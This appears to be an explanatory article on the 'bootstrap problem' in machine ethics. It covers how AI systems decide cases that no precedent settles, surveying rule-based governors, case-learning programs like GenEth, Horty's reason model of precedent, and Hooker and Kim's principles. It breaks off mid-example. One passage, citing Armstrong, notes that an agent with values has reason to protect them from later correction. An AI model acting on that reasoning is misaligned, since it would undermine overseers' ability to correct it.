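# The bootstrap problem in machine ethics: how an AI system can decide well when no earlier case applies

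## What the bootstrap problem is

Machine ethics is a field in which philosophers and computer scientists try to build machines whose decisions are morally acceptable. It differs from computer ethics in the older sense, which concerns how people ought to use their machines. Anderson and Anderson's *Machine Ethics* describes the aim as giving a machine ethical principles or a procedure for working out how to resolve the dilemmas it may meet. Such a machine need not have a mind or free will. Allen, Wallach and Smit's *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) describes the engineering task as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents, and treats whether they really are as a question that can be answered later.

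The bootstrap problem is the difficulty of making a first ethical decision in a kind of situation for which an AI system has no earlier cases. Courts handle unusual disputes by looking for a precedent, an earlier decision that bears on the new case. AI systems also depend on precedent, though less visibly. Their training data consists of past examples, user feedback concerns past outputs, and programmers usually write rules with familiar situations in mind. All of these sources give less guidance in a novel case, meaning one that the system's stored cases, rules or training do not settle.

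### Rules, examples and mixtures of the two

The simplest design for an ethical machine is a set of rules that its designers write in advance. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a common version, the rule-based governor, a separate module that checks every plan the machine makes against a list of rules and blocks any plan that breaks one. People can read and debate such rules before anyone switches the machine on. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) discusses a philosophical argument for the design: a machine that learns only from examples has to infer how people ought to judge from how they do judge, which is a fallacy.

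Somebody has to choose fixed rules beforehand, which limits the situations they can cover. Nallur calls a machine "ethically complete" if it can deal ethically with every situation, including those its designer didn't foresee, and a list of rules is unlikely to achieve this. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) illustrates the problem with a well-known example from legal philosophy. A rule bans vehicles from a park because they endanger pedestrians, but an ambulance has to get in to reach someone who is hurt. The driver knows the rule's purpose and can therefore see that following it would be a mistake. A governor given only the rule's wording would keep the ambulance out.

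Other designers let the machine learn its judgment from examples. In reinforcement learning, the machine acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The designer doesn't have to commit to an ethical theory, but somebody still has to decide what to reward. The drawback for a first decision is that the machine learns by trial and error, and Szabo and Modgil point out that errors can be disastrous when the stakes are moral.

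Language models learn from large amounts of human text, and often also from labelled moral judgments. One collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on everyday situations. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested whether models need such labels. They took four models trained only to predict text and gave them 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, such as the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. An algorithm searched for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model could predict each label from the others and no two labels contradicted each other. The resulting labels matched the human answers at least 81% of the time for every model, including one that had scored barely above chance when asked directly.

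That result matters for the bootstrap problem because it suggests that a language model can apply a good deal of moral judgment to a case that nobody has labelled for it. It is weaker evidence about novel cases, because quitting a job without notice is a familiar subject and an answer counted as right if it agreed with the crowd.

Mixed designs combine rules with learning. Medical ethics recognizes several duties, including respect for a patient's choices and concern for the patient's health. Each is what the philosopher W. D. Ross called a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. The duties come without a ranking, so a machine that has only the duties cannot choose between them when they conflict. In the *AI Magazine* article *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) showed that, in a limited domain, a program could extract a principle for resolving such conflicts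 from examples of correct judgments and then act on it.

Nallur describes an advice program of this kind for nurses. If a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save their life, the program treats the refusal as less than fully autonomous, because the patient may not foresee the consequences. It then advises the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind. The nurse could ignore the advice, and nobody tested the program with users on a ward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) also describes a mixed system, but one that starts with a reinforcement learner and adds a component that reasons about norms.

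Whichever design they choose, designers need a starting point, and one candidate is moral intuition, a judgment that something is right or wrong which does not come from an argument. For example, most people judge that it would be wrong to push a bystander off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, well before they can say why. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson say they modelled their method on John Rawls's reflective equilibrium. In this method, a thinker generalizes from intuitions about particular cases, tests the generalization on further cases, and repeats until principle and intuition agree.

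The rival candidate is first principles, which are starting rules that their proponents justify by reason alone and not by verdicts on cases. Most rule-based systems contain commands such as "do not lie", which the machine cannot criticize because they are given to it. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* proposes to replace these commands with a principle from Immanuel Kant that neither commands nor forbids any specific action, so that designers need not list their intuitions one by one. Whether such a principle avoids intuition is disputed.

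### The name and the triage case

The name "bootstrap problem" comes from a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, by Gomez, an independent researcher in Mount Pleasant, Iowa. The post describes a trial that ran from September to November 2024, so it dates from that November or later. A forum notice on the post cites "Insufficient Quality for AI Content" and the forum's bar on work that relies heavily on language models. According to Gomez's profile, a paper on the same subject is under review at the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. None of this gives the post much authority, and its proposed remedy, a log of failures combined with conditions for halting, needs better support than the post provides. However, its central scenario introduces the problem clearly.

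A hospital emergency department uses an AI system to help with triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A patient arrives with an unusual drug interaction and comes from a population with little representation in the system's training data. The system has never handled such a case. It must make a recommendation immediately, with no time to gather feedback, train further or consult anyone. What should constrain that recommendation?

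Gomez objects that the usual methods of making AI systems behave well work over time. For example, when developers train a system on human feedback, people rate its outputs and the training shifts it towards the outputs they rated highly. Nobody can rate a recommendation before the system has made it, but the system in the scenario has presumably had ratings on thousands of other recommendations. Some of what it learned from them, such as being candid about uncertainty or avoiding irreversible risks, may well guide it here even though it has no precedent for the drug interaction.

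In this scenario, the system mostly lacks knowledge of pharmacology. It doesn't need a new moral principle to know that it should avoid poisoning the patient. The ethical questions are how much risk to accept on the patient's behalf while facts are missing, and how plainly to tell the staff that they are missing.

The word "bootstrapping" has two other established uses that are easy to confuse with this one. In AI alignment, it usually means using a weakly aligned AI to help build a better aligned one. In epistemology, it means using a source's own outputs as evidence that it is reliable, as when a driver concludes that a fuel gauge is accurate because it has always agreed with its own readings.

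### What "no precedent" can mean

The phrase "no precedent" runs together at least three different gaps, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

Sometimes the decision is familiar and only the machine making it is new. Allen and colleagues discuss driverless trains, which the London Underground first tested in April 1964. Rail workers feared for their jobs and passengers doubted the safety claims, so London Transport kept human drivers in charge of taking trains through stations. By 2006 computers were doing that on the Central Line, with a human driver still in the cab. There were already precedents for driving a train and agreement about what a safe stop looks like, but passengers lacked evidence that this particular system would make the right decisions. The remedy is to build a track record under supervision, as operators in Paris, Barcelona and Copenhagen were also doing, and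 more moral philosophy would have added little.

A machine can have an excellent track record and still face a situation unlike any recorded case. Szabo and Modgil give an example based on the Moral Machine, a large study that collected people's judgments on how self-driving cars should behave in accidents. In the example, participants consider a car in a one-way tunnel that can either drive straight on and kill three pedestrians, or swerve sharply and probably kill its passenger against the wall. They judge that it should swerve. A real car then faces this choice in a slightly wider tunnel, where it could also slide along the wall, possibly injuring the passenger and seriously injuring the nearest pedestrian. None of the participants considered that option.

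Neither a million miles of safe driving nor a recount of the old votes would close this gap. A person or an AI system has to reason from the considerations behind the earlier verdict. Szabo and Modgil argue that the sharp swerve was a duty only because the alternative was three deaths. Once a less drastic option exists, they say, the swerve becomes supererogatory, meaning good but more than morality demands. Anyone who disagreed with them would be disputing their reasons rather than what the participants said.

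Reasoning from scratch also carries risks, as another of Szabo and Modgil's examples shows. A small firefighting robot enters a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. An unconscious patient is in one room and a stock of insulin is in another, and the robot can save only one of them. Many diabetics will need the insulin if the blockade continues. The robot calculates in a hurry, predicts a long blockade and chooses the insulin. A more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end fairly soon.

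Szabo and Modgil therefore propose multiplying each moral theory's weight by a number between 0 and 1 for each available action. They set this number at 0.1 for the robot's calculation in favour of the insulin. They would also reduce the weight of rule-based theories in novel situations, for the reason given in the ambulance example. Each adjustment is sensible alone, but in an unfamiliar emergency the rules fit badly and the forecasts are poor, so both adjustments apply and everything the machine might consult gets less weight.

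In other cases, people have not agreed on any principle to reason from. Allen and colleagues give the example of computers, which made copying information so easy that they undermined the existing legal standards for intellectual property and forced a re-evaluation of copyright law. A larger case base (the stored set of decided cases that a system consults) would not have helped, because the many past verdicts on copying assumed that it took effort. Allen and colleagues quote Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the values built into technology, on the need to grapple with the "new demands" that information technology places on moral principles themselves.

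A similar problem arises when there are too many principles. Nallur asks whether an emergency system should prioritize a wounded adult with a higher chance of recovery or children regardless of their condition. A principle supports each policy, and Nallur finds that researchers don't agree on which ethical theory suits any given domain. In such cases people have to settle the principle through legislation, professional bodies or public argument, preferably before a machine needs it, because a machine that settled it alone would be setting policy for everyone it served.

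The triage scenario can fit any of these descriptions, depending on its details. If the medical literature documents the drug interaction and it is new only to the system, the hospital should have tested the system more widely or connected it to the literature. If no doctor has ever recorded the interaction, the system has to work from what is known about each drug and from the duty to avoid harm. If the department has one free bed and two patients with equally good claims to it, the hospital needs a policy, because better data and better inference will not settle who gets the bed.

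### An older difficulty

Machine ethicists described the problem long before it had this name. Allen and colleagues wrote in 2006 that engineers often cannot predict how a complex system will act in a new situation, partly because hundreds of people work on each machine and possibly none of them understands the whole. They wrote that if engineers treated ethics as one more set of constraints for a program to satisfy, the result would be a "bounded morality", inoffensive as long as every situation fits the constraints its designers predicted.

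The philosopher James Moor drew a related distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent reacts automatically to given situations. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a safe autopilot. The autopilot's safety depends on somebody having already thought through the situations it meets. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information to reach a judgment. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, in Philosophy Now, says such an agent can be thought of as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics".

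In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) reported that researchers in the field agreed only on a minimum, in which artificial moral agents would do their intended job safely but were "not necessarily able to extend moral reasoning to novel situations". Much of the field also assumed that engineers could test a machine in conditions close to those where it would work. Shulman and colleagues doubted that this would hold for very capable systems, whose knowledge, abilities and incentives would keep changing after the tests.

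Shulman and colleagues preferred what the writer Gary Drescher calls a choice machine. It has a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible outcome, and it picks the action with the highest expected value. A situation-action machine instead has rules that link particular stimuli to responses, and it copes badly when the stimulus is new. A choice machine can respond sensibly to circumstances that nobody foresaw, provided that its values are right. The researchers admit that this is a demanding condition, because the values would have to reflect humanity's fully, and people cannot find out by introspection what causes their own moral intuitions.

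A machine also can't start without values and discover them later. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent with no motivations would have no reason to do anything, including learn. An agent that starts with values will usually have a reason to protect them from later correction, since changing them would make it worse at achieving its current goals.

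## Checking whether earlier cases settle a new one

A machine has to start with some values, and one way to supply them is to give it cases that people have already decided. Many new situations are close enough to a decided case to get the same verdict, so a system should check its case base before reasoning from principles. The check is easy to get wrong because a program compares descriptions of situations, which can leave out details that matter.

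### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) describe programs that extract principles from cases on which ethicists agree. The first of these programs, MedEthEx, advises a health-care worker whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It scores each option on the duties to avoid harming the patient, do the patient good, and respect the patient's autonomy. Scores range from 2 (the option fully satisfies the duty) to −2 (the option seriously violates it).

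A later system, EthEl, applies the same duties to a robot in a care home. The robot reminds residents to take their medication. If a resident refuses, it can notify an overseer or let the matter rest. Suppose the medicine would do the resident some good and missing it would cause no harm. In the order harm, benefit, autonomy, the scores are:

- Notify: (0, 1, −2)
- Don't notify: (0, −1, 2)

Notifying helps the resident's health a little but seriously intrudes on the resident's own decision. Subtracting the Notify scores from the Don't notify scores gives (0, −2, 4), so not notifying is two points worse for benefit and four points better for autonomy.

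Those numbers don't determine how much benefit a given amount of autonomy is worth. Adding up the scores would assume that a point on one duty always equals a point on another. Anderson and Anderson instead took the answer from ethicists' verdicts, using inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a general rule to fit a set of examples. The program begins with a rule on which every action is preferable to every other, which is too broad. It then receives cases with the correct verdicts, and the same cases with the verdicts reversed as examples of mistakes. It tightens the rule by requiring minimum differences in score until the rule covers all the correct verdicts and none of the reversed ones.

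MedEthEx needed only four cases. It arrived at the principle that a health-care worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. EthEl uses the same principle. The resident in the example has made a fully autonomous decision, so the robot doesn't notify anyone. (John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim have since re-analysed the case without relying on ethicists' verdicts.)

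With three duties and this scale, the refusal dilemma has only 18 possible cases, and the principle gave the expert answer in all 14 that the program had not seen. This is good evidence that a principle learned from a few examples can settle other cases of the same kind. However, the 14 cases only combined familiar scores in new ways. The expert answers also came from a single published discussion, which Anderson and Anderson assumed other bioethicists would accept.

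An overseer tells EthEl how much harm or lost benefit a missed dose could cause and how many hours that would take. The robot updates its scores as the hours pass, so nobody has to supply a separate verdict for each hour. In a scenario from Anderson and Anderson, a resident who is busy talking puts off a pill, and the robot accepts the delay. Later the resident ignores a second reminder. By then a doctor has indicated that missing the dose will soon cause a lot of pain, so the robot fetches a nurse.

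Their program GenEth has no built-in list of duties. An ethicist enters a dilemma, the features that matter in it and the preferable action, and the program infers the duties. It also looks for contradictions. Suppose ethicists accept the refusal in the medication case, but want the robot to notify a nurse when another resident with identical scores has an infectious disease. The same scores cannot justify opposite verdicts, so either one verdict is a mistake or the description is missing a feature. Here the missing feature is the danger to other residents, which the ethicist has to add.

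Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on each question. But about 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed 85% of the time.

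GenEth derived its principle for assisted driving from six cases in which an automatic control either should or should not take over from the driver, and the principle can fail in situations those cases don't cover. Under one clause, the preferable action is the one that better keeps the car in its lane. Under another, it is the one that better prevents imminent harm to people. These clauses conflict if a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian and the automatic control would steer back. Taking control satisfies the lane clause and leaving the driver alone satisfies the harm clause, so the principle ranks each action above the other. The design lets a system choose any of several equally preferable actions, so a car that treated this result as a tie might steer into the pedestrian. One more training case would probably fix the fault, but only if someone anticipated the situation.

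Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, point out that GenEth's principles apply to new cases only where the same features matter. Their own method uses decided cases to estimate a numerical weight for each reason. Once every reason has a weight, a program can compare any combination of them, including combinations that nobody has judged. But this hides whether the earlier cases require a verdict or the program has extrapolated it from them. That difference matters if, as Anderson and Anderson maintain, "machines should not be making decisions where there is no consensus" among ethicists. A system that follows their advice needs a way to tell when the agreed cases don't settle a new one.

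### What a precedent requires

The reason model of precedent can show that earlier cases leave a question open. *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty, 2025) develops the model as an account of the common law, which courts build up through their decisions. At a 2023 seminar, Ilaria Canavotto presented joint work with Horty and Eric Pacuit on using the model in machine ethics (reported in Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, *Normative Reasoning for AI*). One possible application is a robot childminder, which Canavotto also discusses in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023).

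Horty's household example suggests why childminding is a good fit. Nine-year-old Emma has not finished her dinner but asks to stay up and watch TV. One parent, Jo, agrees because Emma is nine. The next night, twelve-year-old Max, who has finished neither dinner nor homework, asks the other parent, Jack, who refuses because of the homework. Max can complain that Jo let Emma stay up, but Emma had done her homework, so Jo's decision did not rank age above unfinished homework. Jack could not have given the unfinished dinner as his reason, because Jo had already ranked age above that. A robot could learn from both parents like this without either of them writing a full set of household rules.

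The model describes each situation as a set of factors, each favouring one side or the other. A reason is a group of factors that all favour the same side. A decided case consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason the decider relied on. In *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*, Canavotto defines the priorities that a decision creates. If someone decides a situation X on the basis of a reason R, then R and any larger reason that contains it outrank every opposing reason in X. A case base is inconsistent if it ranks each of two reasons above the other. Someone who starts with a consistent case base may make a new decision only if it keeps the case base consistent.

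Take the care-home robot again, with two factors for notifying the nurse and two against:

- n1: missing the dose will cause pain
- n2: the resident also missed the previous dose
- d1: the resident has clearly refused
- d2: the resident has asked the robot not to tell the nurse

At first the case base is empty, so it contains no priorities that a decision could contradict. If n1 and d1 are both present, the robot may notify because of n1 or not notify because of d1. The model keeps new decisions consistent with earlier ones, so it can't guide a robot that has no earlier decisions.

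Suppose the head nurse now decides that when n1 and d1 are present, the robot should notify, because of n1. This ranks n1 above d1, with the following results for new situations:

| Factors present | Outcome | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| n1, n2, d1 | Must notify | Not notifying would rank d1 above n1 |
| n1, d1, d2 | Free | Nobody has compared n1 with d2, or with d1 and d2 together |
| n2, d1 | Free | Nobody has compared n2 with d1 |

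There are nine possible combinations with at least one factor on each side, and the nurse's decision settles two of them.

Even when earlier cases leave the outcome open, they can rule out some justifications for it. When n1, d1 and d2 are all present, the robot may cite d2, or d1 and d2 together, as its reason for not involving the nurse. It may not cite d1 alone, because the head nurse has already ranked n1 above d1.

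The recorded reason affects how many new cases a precedent settles. Suppose the head nurse's first case had contained n1, n2 and d1, and the decision had again been to notify. If the reason was n1 alone, the robot must also notify when only n1 and d1 are present. If the reason was n1 and n2 together, the robot may decide that simpler case either way. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) also describes a "result model", which treats all the factors on the winning side as the reason. A system that records verdicts without reasons has to use something like the result model, so its precedents settle fewer new cases.

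Checking a decision against past cases takes little computing. With ten factors on each side there are over a million pairs of opposing reasons, but Canavotto proves that a program needs to check only pairs drawn from the new decision and the past cases. With 1,000 precedents split evenly between the two sides, that means at most 1,500 pairs. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* also identifies simple criteria for this check, based on the relevant differences between a precedent and the new case.

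Real decision-makers contradict each other, as Jack and Jo surely would before long. Canavotto therefore studies a weaker requirement, suggested by Horty, that a new decision must not add a contradiction. In one example, people who move abroad ask to change where they pay income tax. Mr. A had a permanent job in the new country but lost because he had spent only one month there. Mrs. B had also spent only one month there, and had a job and a local bank account. She won because of the job. The two cases conflict over whether a job outranks a short stay. Mr. C has the same short stay and a job, but also owns a house back home. He must lose, because the decision against Mr. A already ranks the short stay above the job, and the decision for Mrs. B does not help him, since she had no house back home.

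Canavotto proves that even with a contradictory case base, every situation either has one required outcome or leaves both open. If precedents support both outcomes in an open case, Canavotto suggests counting how many support and how many oppose each possible decision. This gives some guidance when there are many relevant precedents, but it can't help when there are no precedents.

### Features missing from the list

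The reason model uses only factors that somebody has already listed. Suppose the resident has accused the nurse on duty of rough handling. Most people would want the robot to find a different nurse. If the list contains no such factor, the robot's description of the situation includes only n1 and d1, and the model requires it to notify the nurse on duty. This answer looks as secure as one based on a complete description. A missing factor can therefore be more dangerous than an open question, because the robot can at least detect that a question is open.

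*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* gives a starker example. A robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge, and people sometimes fall into the water. If the robot has not yet learned that a drowning person is a reason to attempt a rescue, it carries on with the delivery. A moral judge, such as a group of the system's stakeholders, then tells the robot that it had a reason to stop, and the robot adds this reason to those it already has. This is too late to help the person in the water, but the robot can apply the reason when someone else falls in.

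*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) calls an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it overall, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist do. Checking a case base can establish internal justification at most. The delivery robot's records were in order, but they contained no reason for it to stop.

Even a good list can describe a situation at more than one level. A missed dose and a fall are specific factors, but both might count towards an intermediate factor such as danger to health. Trevor Bench-Capon argues that intermediate factors should not help determine what precedents require. Canavotto and Horty disagree in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*. The dispute matters in practice because the two levels of description can lead to different outcomes for the same case.

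Language models might avoid the problem because they can read a description in ordinary words. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) tests whether they can find the significant distinctions between a new case and a precedent, which are the differences that one side can emphasize and the other cannot downplay. A model gets credit only if it finds exactly the right set. But the test supplies the factors and a hierarchy that relates them, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can notice an unlisted factor. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs may catch some of these cases, but it would not flag the accused nurse's case, because that input resembles familiar ones.

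### Gaps in written rules

Hand-written rules cannot cover every situation. A care robot might have rules about medication, falls and visitors, but none that applies when a resident asks it to delete a recording of a family argument. Its response then depends on the software's default, which somebody chose without thinking about recordings. The robot deletes the recording if the default allows whatever no rule forbids, and refuses if the default allows only what some rule permits.

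Two rules can also conflict. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) presents a formal method for resolving conflicts between norms that change over time. Suppose your sister told you weeks ago not to help her cook, but has just asked you to help with the vegetables. Most people would easily see that the new request replaces the old instruction.

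A new case is harder to settle when both rules still hold. In the bridge example, one person may be drowning while another stands on the bridge, blocking the robot's path. One rule requires a rescue, and another requires the robot to wait so that it doesn't push anyone in. Baum and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that gives the rescue priority. If a robot has no priority between two such rules, the method can produce two incompatible sets of obligations, and the robot picks one at random. Random choice makes sense when two options are equally good, but here the robot may lack a priority only because nobody has compared the options yet. The robot's operators could easily mistake the result for a considered decision.

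In other cases a rule clearly applies, but a word in it has no settled meaning in the new setting. A rule against harming residents is clear enough when the robot might drop someone. But suppose a family asks the robot to talk to a resident with dementia in the voice of the resident's dead husband. This could be a comfort, a cruel deception, or both, and the robot's designers probably never considered whether it counts as "harm". Rules for people have the same problem. Louise Dennis, whose talk Ciabattoni and colleagues summarize, helped to formalize the UK Highway Code and found that some of its rules, such as the instruction to "be considerate to other road users", rely on norms that the code does not spell out.

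Horty extends the reason model to vague words, so that earlier decisions about whether a word applies can constrain later ones. This would help the robot once somebody had ruled on imitating the dead, but the first ruling would again have no earlier case to constrain it.

### Questions new to a court

Courts also face cases that precedent doesn't settle, and they usually have to decide anyway. Lawyers call a question that no court in the jurisdiction has decided a case of first impression. Liu and colleagues give an example about trade secrets. In a precedent, the defendant obtained a secret by deceiving the plaintiff, and the court found for the plaintiff because of the deception, even though the information was available elsewhere. If a later case involves the same deception and only that availability favors the defendant, the court must find for the plaintiff to be consistent with the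 precedent. But if the defendant instead bribed an employee, and anyone could have reverse-engineered the product, no precedent in the example ranks either factor above the other. Liu and colleagues classify such a case as indeterminate, and the judge may develop the law in either direction.

The court decides and gives its reason, which creates a priority that later courts must respect. Later courts can still narrow the earlier rule by adding an exception, as Jack did with bedtime, as long as the narrower rule supports the outcomes of the earlier cases that relied on the original. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* argues that courts are best thought of as building a shared priority ordering on reasons, case by case, rather than as making and changing rules.

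A machine could copy the procedure by deciding a free case, recording its reason and treating the decision as binding from then on. But consistency alone is a weak safeguard, because a robot whose first decision ranked the staff's convenience above a resident's pain could apply that ranking consistently for years. A court's first decision has other safeguards, including a public hearing, a trained judge and the possibility of appeal.

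Courts also have some protection against missing factors, because the lawyers on each side look for any feature of the case that helps their client, including features that no earlier court has discussed. Nobody does this for the resident arguing with a robot about a pill, so a machine's decision in a free case should not become a precedent until a person with the authority to make that decision has confirmed it.

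### Forced, free or undescribed

For any new case, a designer or supervisor can ask whether the outcome is forced, free or undescribed. It is forced if only one outcome is consistent with the earlier decisions, and free if more than one is. It is undescribed if the system cannot represent a feature of the situation that matters. This last possibility needs checking first, because an incomplete description can make either of the other answers wrong. The program cannot do this check alone, but staff can help by looking for anything about the case that would change their own judgment and is missing from the system's list of features.

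Suppose the system's form for the triage patient with the unusual drug interaction has a box for known interactions, and the box is empty because nobody has recorded this one. Past cases with an empty box might then force the system to recommend the drug, because the form doesn't distinguish a combination that doctors have found safe from one they have never studied.

Once the hospital adds "nobody has studied this combination" as a factor against giving the drug, the old cases no longer force that recommendation, and the outcome becomes free. If the hospital had a precedent in which doctors withheld an unstudied combination from a stable patient until a pharmacist had reviewed it, the outcome would be forced again for another stable patient. If this patient is too ill to wait, the urgency is a new factor in favor of giving the drug, and the system needs something besides precedent to decide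 between the two factors.

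## Deriving a verdict from first principles

When no earlier decision ranks the urgency of a patient's condition against the risk of an unstudied drug combination, a triage system could try to derive the ranking from principles that don't rest on verdicts about cases. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) proposes such principles. Hooker and Kim build on Anderson and Anderson's work but object to training a machine on ethicists' verdicts. Anderson and Anderson would keep machines from deciding anything on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine sometimes has to choose, because "not making a choice is itself a choice". If the triage system makes no decision, the patient goes without the drug, at least until a person steps in.

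Hooker and Kim also argue that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. The review they cite supports this only indirectly, because it compares ethicists' beliefs with their conduct. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites more direct studies, in which irrelevant factors swayed ethicists' judgments about as easily as lay people's.

### Actions as conditional plans

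For Hooker and Kim, an action differs from mere behaviour because the agent has reasons for it. A theft has a rationale, however bad, while a sneeze has only causes. Because actions have reasons, each one has the conditional form "if these considerations apply, do this", which Hooker and Kim call an action plan. Action plans suit computers, whose programs already contain many instructions like "if this, then that". Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent, so they ask whether a person could ethically give the machine a certain rule.

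Their main example is a shopper who sees watches in an open case with no guards or cameras nearby, and steals one. The plan has two reasons and an action:

- C1: I would like a new watch.
- C2: I can get away with stealing one.
- A: I will steal the watch.

In symbols, this is C1 ∧ C2 ⇒ A, where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means that the shopper takes C1 and C2 together as sufficient reason for A.

A plan must be as general as the agent's real reasons allow. Suppose an ambulance driver is late for an appointment with the boss, finds the traffic heavy, and turns on the siren although there is no emergency. The driver might describe the plan as "use the siren when heavy traffic would make me late for my boss and I can get away with it". But the same driver would also use the siren when engine trouble had delayed a trip to pick up the children from day care. The real reasons are that it is important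 to be on time, that the driver will be late without the siren, and that nobody will punish its use. Hooker and Kim state the requirement as follows, with C and C′ standing for sets of reasons:

If C ⇒ A is an action plan, and C′ implies C but C does not imply C′, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan.

Without this rule, agents could justify almost anything by adding details to their reasons. Few ambulance drivers are late for a meeting with the boss in heavy traffic, so if all those who were used the siren, the city might not notice. If drivers used it whenever they were in a hurry, the city would crack down. Somebody still has to identify the real reasons, which may itself take moral judgment.

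### Three principles for testing a plan

Hooker and Kim derive their principles from the idea that the validity of reasoning doesn't depend on who is doing it. If my reasons justify my action, they justify the same action for anyone to whom they apply. The generalization principle therefore requires that I can rationally believe my reasons are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting as I do. For an agent a with reasons C and action A, the formula is:

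◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) )

P means "it is physically possible that", ∀x means "for every agent x", and ◇ means "a can rationally believe that". The shopper's plan fails because if everyone who could get away with stealing a watch did so, the shop would lock up the watches, and C2 would no longer be true.

The joint autonomy principle forbids plans that interfere with other people's plans. Agent a violates the joint autonomy of a group of agents a₁, a₂ and so on, who have reasons Cᵢ for actions Aᵢ, when:

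□P( C(a) ∧ ⋀Cᵢ(aᵢ) ) ∧ □( A(a) ↪ ¬⋀Aᵢ(aᵢ) )

Here □ means "a cannot rationally deny that", ↪ means "interferes with", ¬ means "not", and ⋀ joins the statements about everyone in the group. In words, a must accept that all the reasons could apply at once, and that a's action would stop at least one of the others from doing what they plan. The word "joint" covers cases such as throwing a bomb into a crowd, which is certain to stop somebody's plans even though the bomber can't say whose.

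Some coercion is compatible with autonomy because plans are conditional. Suppose you plan to cross the street if no cars are coming. If I drag you back from a car you haven't seen, I don't interfere with your plan, because you never planned to walk in front of a car. I would interfere with it if the road were empty.

Kim and colleagues defend the principle by arguing that anyone who violates another person's autonomy endorses the same treatment of themselves by anyone with the same reasons. They conclude that such a person contradicts themselves by deciding not to do what they have decided to do. This does not follow, because two applicants for the same job can each accept that the other has equally good reason to try to get it, and still try without contradicting themselves.

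The utilitarian principle requires an action that the agent can rationally believe produces at least as much total expected benefit, or utility, as any permitted alternative:

◇∀A′( u(A(a), C(a)) ≥ u(A′(a), C(a)) )

The function u measures expected utility, and A′ ranges only over available actions that pass the other two tests. This restriction matters in Hooker and Kim's example of a company that falsely testifies against a manager to please the media and raise its share price. Prison would block the manager's plans, so false testimony is excluded from the utility comparison, however many shareholders would gain.

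Applying these principles requires facts about the world. Kim and colleagues say that each principle yields a "test proposition" that must be true for a given plan to be ethical. Researchers could evaluate the theft by asking shop owners what they would do if theft became widespread. To decide whether a self-driving car may pull into traffic without waiting for a gap, they could find out what local drivers expect, since the manoeuvre is dangerous only where nobody makes allowances for it. A car could therefore get a well-founded verdict in a new city without any decided cases from there.

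In another of their examples, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while a second car follows close behind. Failing to brake would certainly kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so it violates autonomy. Braking might cause a crash, but the driver can rationally believe that the car behind will stop in time, so braking does not violate autonomy. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker 2019), an earlier version of the paper, adds that surveying drivers about this case has little point, because the answer is a matter of physics.

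The verdict is plausible and relies on no precedent. However, braking would still pass if a safe stop were possible but unlikely. Suppose the vehicle behind were a full coach that would probably crash. The driver could still rationally believe that the coach might stop, so the test would again permit braking and forbid carrying on. The number of passengers would not affect the verdict, because the utilitarian principle only compares options that have passed the other tests.

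### The medication case again

Hooker and Kim apply their principles to the patient who refuses a medicine that would bring a small benefit. The ethicists had concluded that the system should not notify the overseer. Hooker and Kim assume that notifying has the higher expected utility, since the medicine would make the patient more comfortable, and that neither option violates the generalization principle. They argue that notifying does not violate the patient's autonomy. The patient may prefer that the overseer not know, but a preference is not an action plan, and the overseer's knowledge doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. On these assumptions the principles favour notifying, contrary to the ethicists' answer. Hooker and Kim checked the book that answer came from and found no justification for it except its authors' expert opinion.

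This shows that a system can derive a verdict from the principles alone and even overturn a stored one. But the new verdict depends on a narrow definition of autonomy and on details of the care home. If the patient planned to spend the evening undisturbed, and the overseer always came to argue when notified, notifying the overseer would interfere with the patient's plan after all.

Hooker and Kim go on to consider a version in which notifying does interfere, because patients who miss their medicine lose certain privileges. Suppose the privilege is an outing. The system's rule and two plans that a patient might have are:

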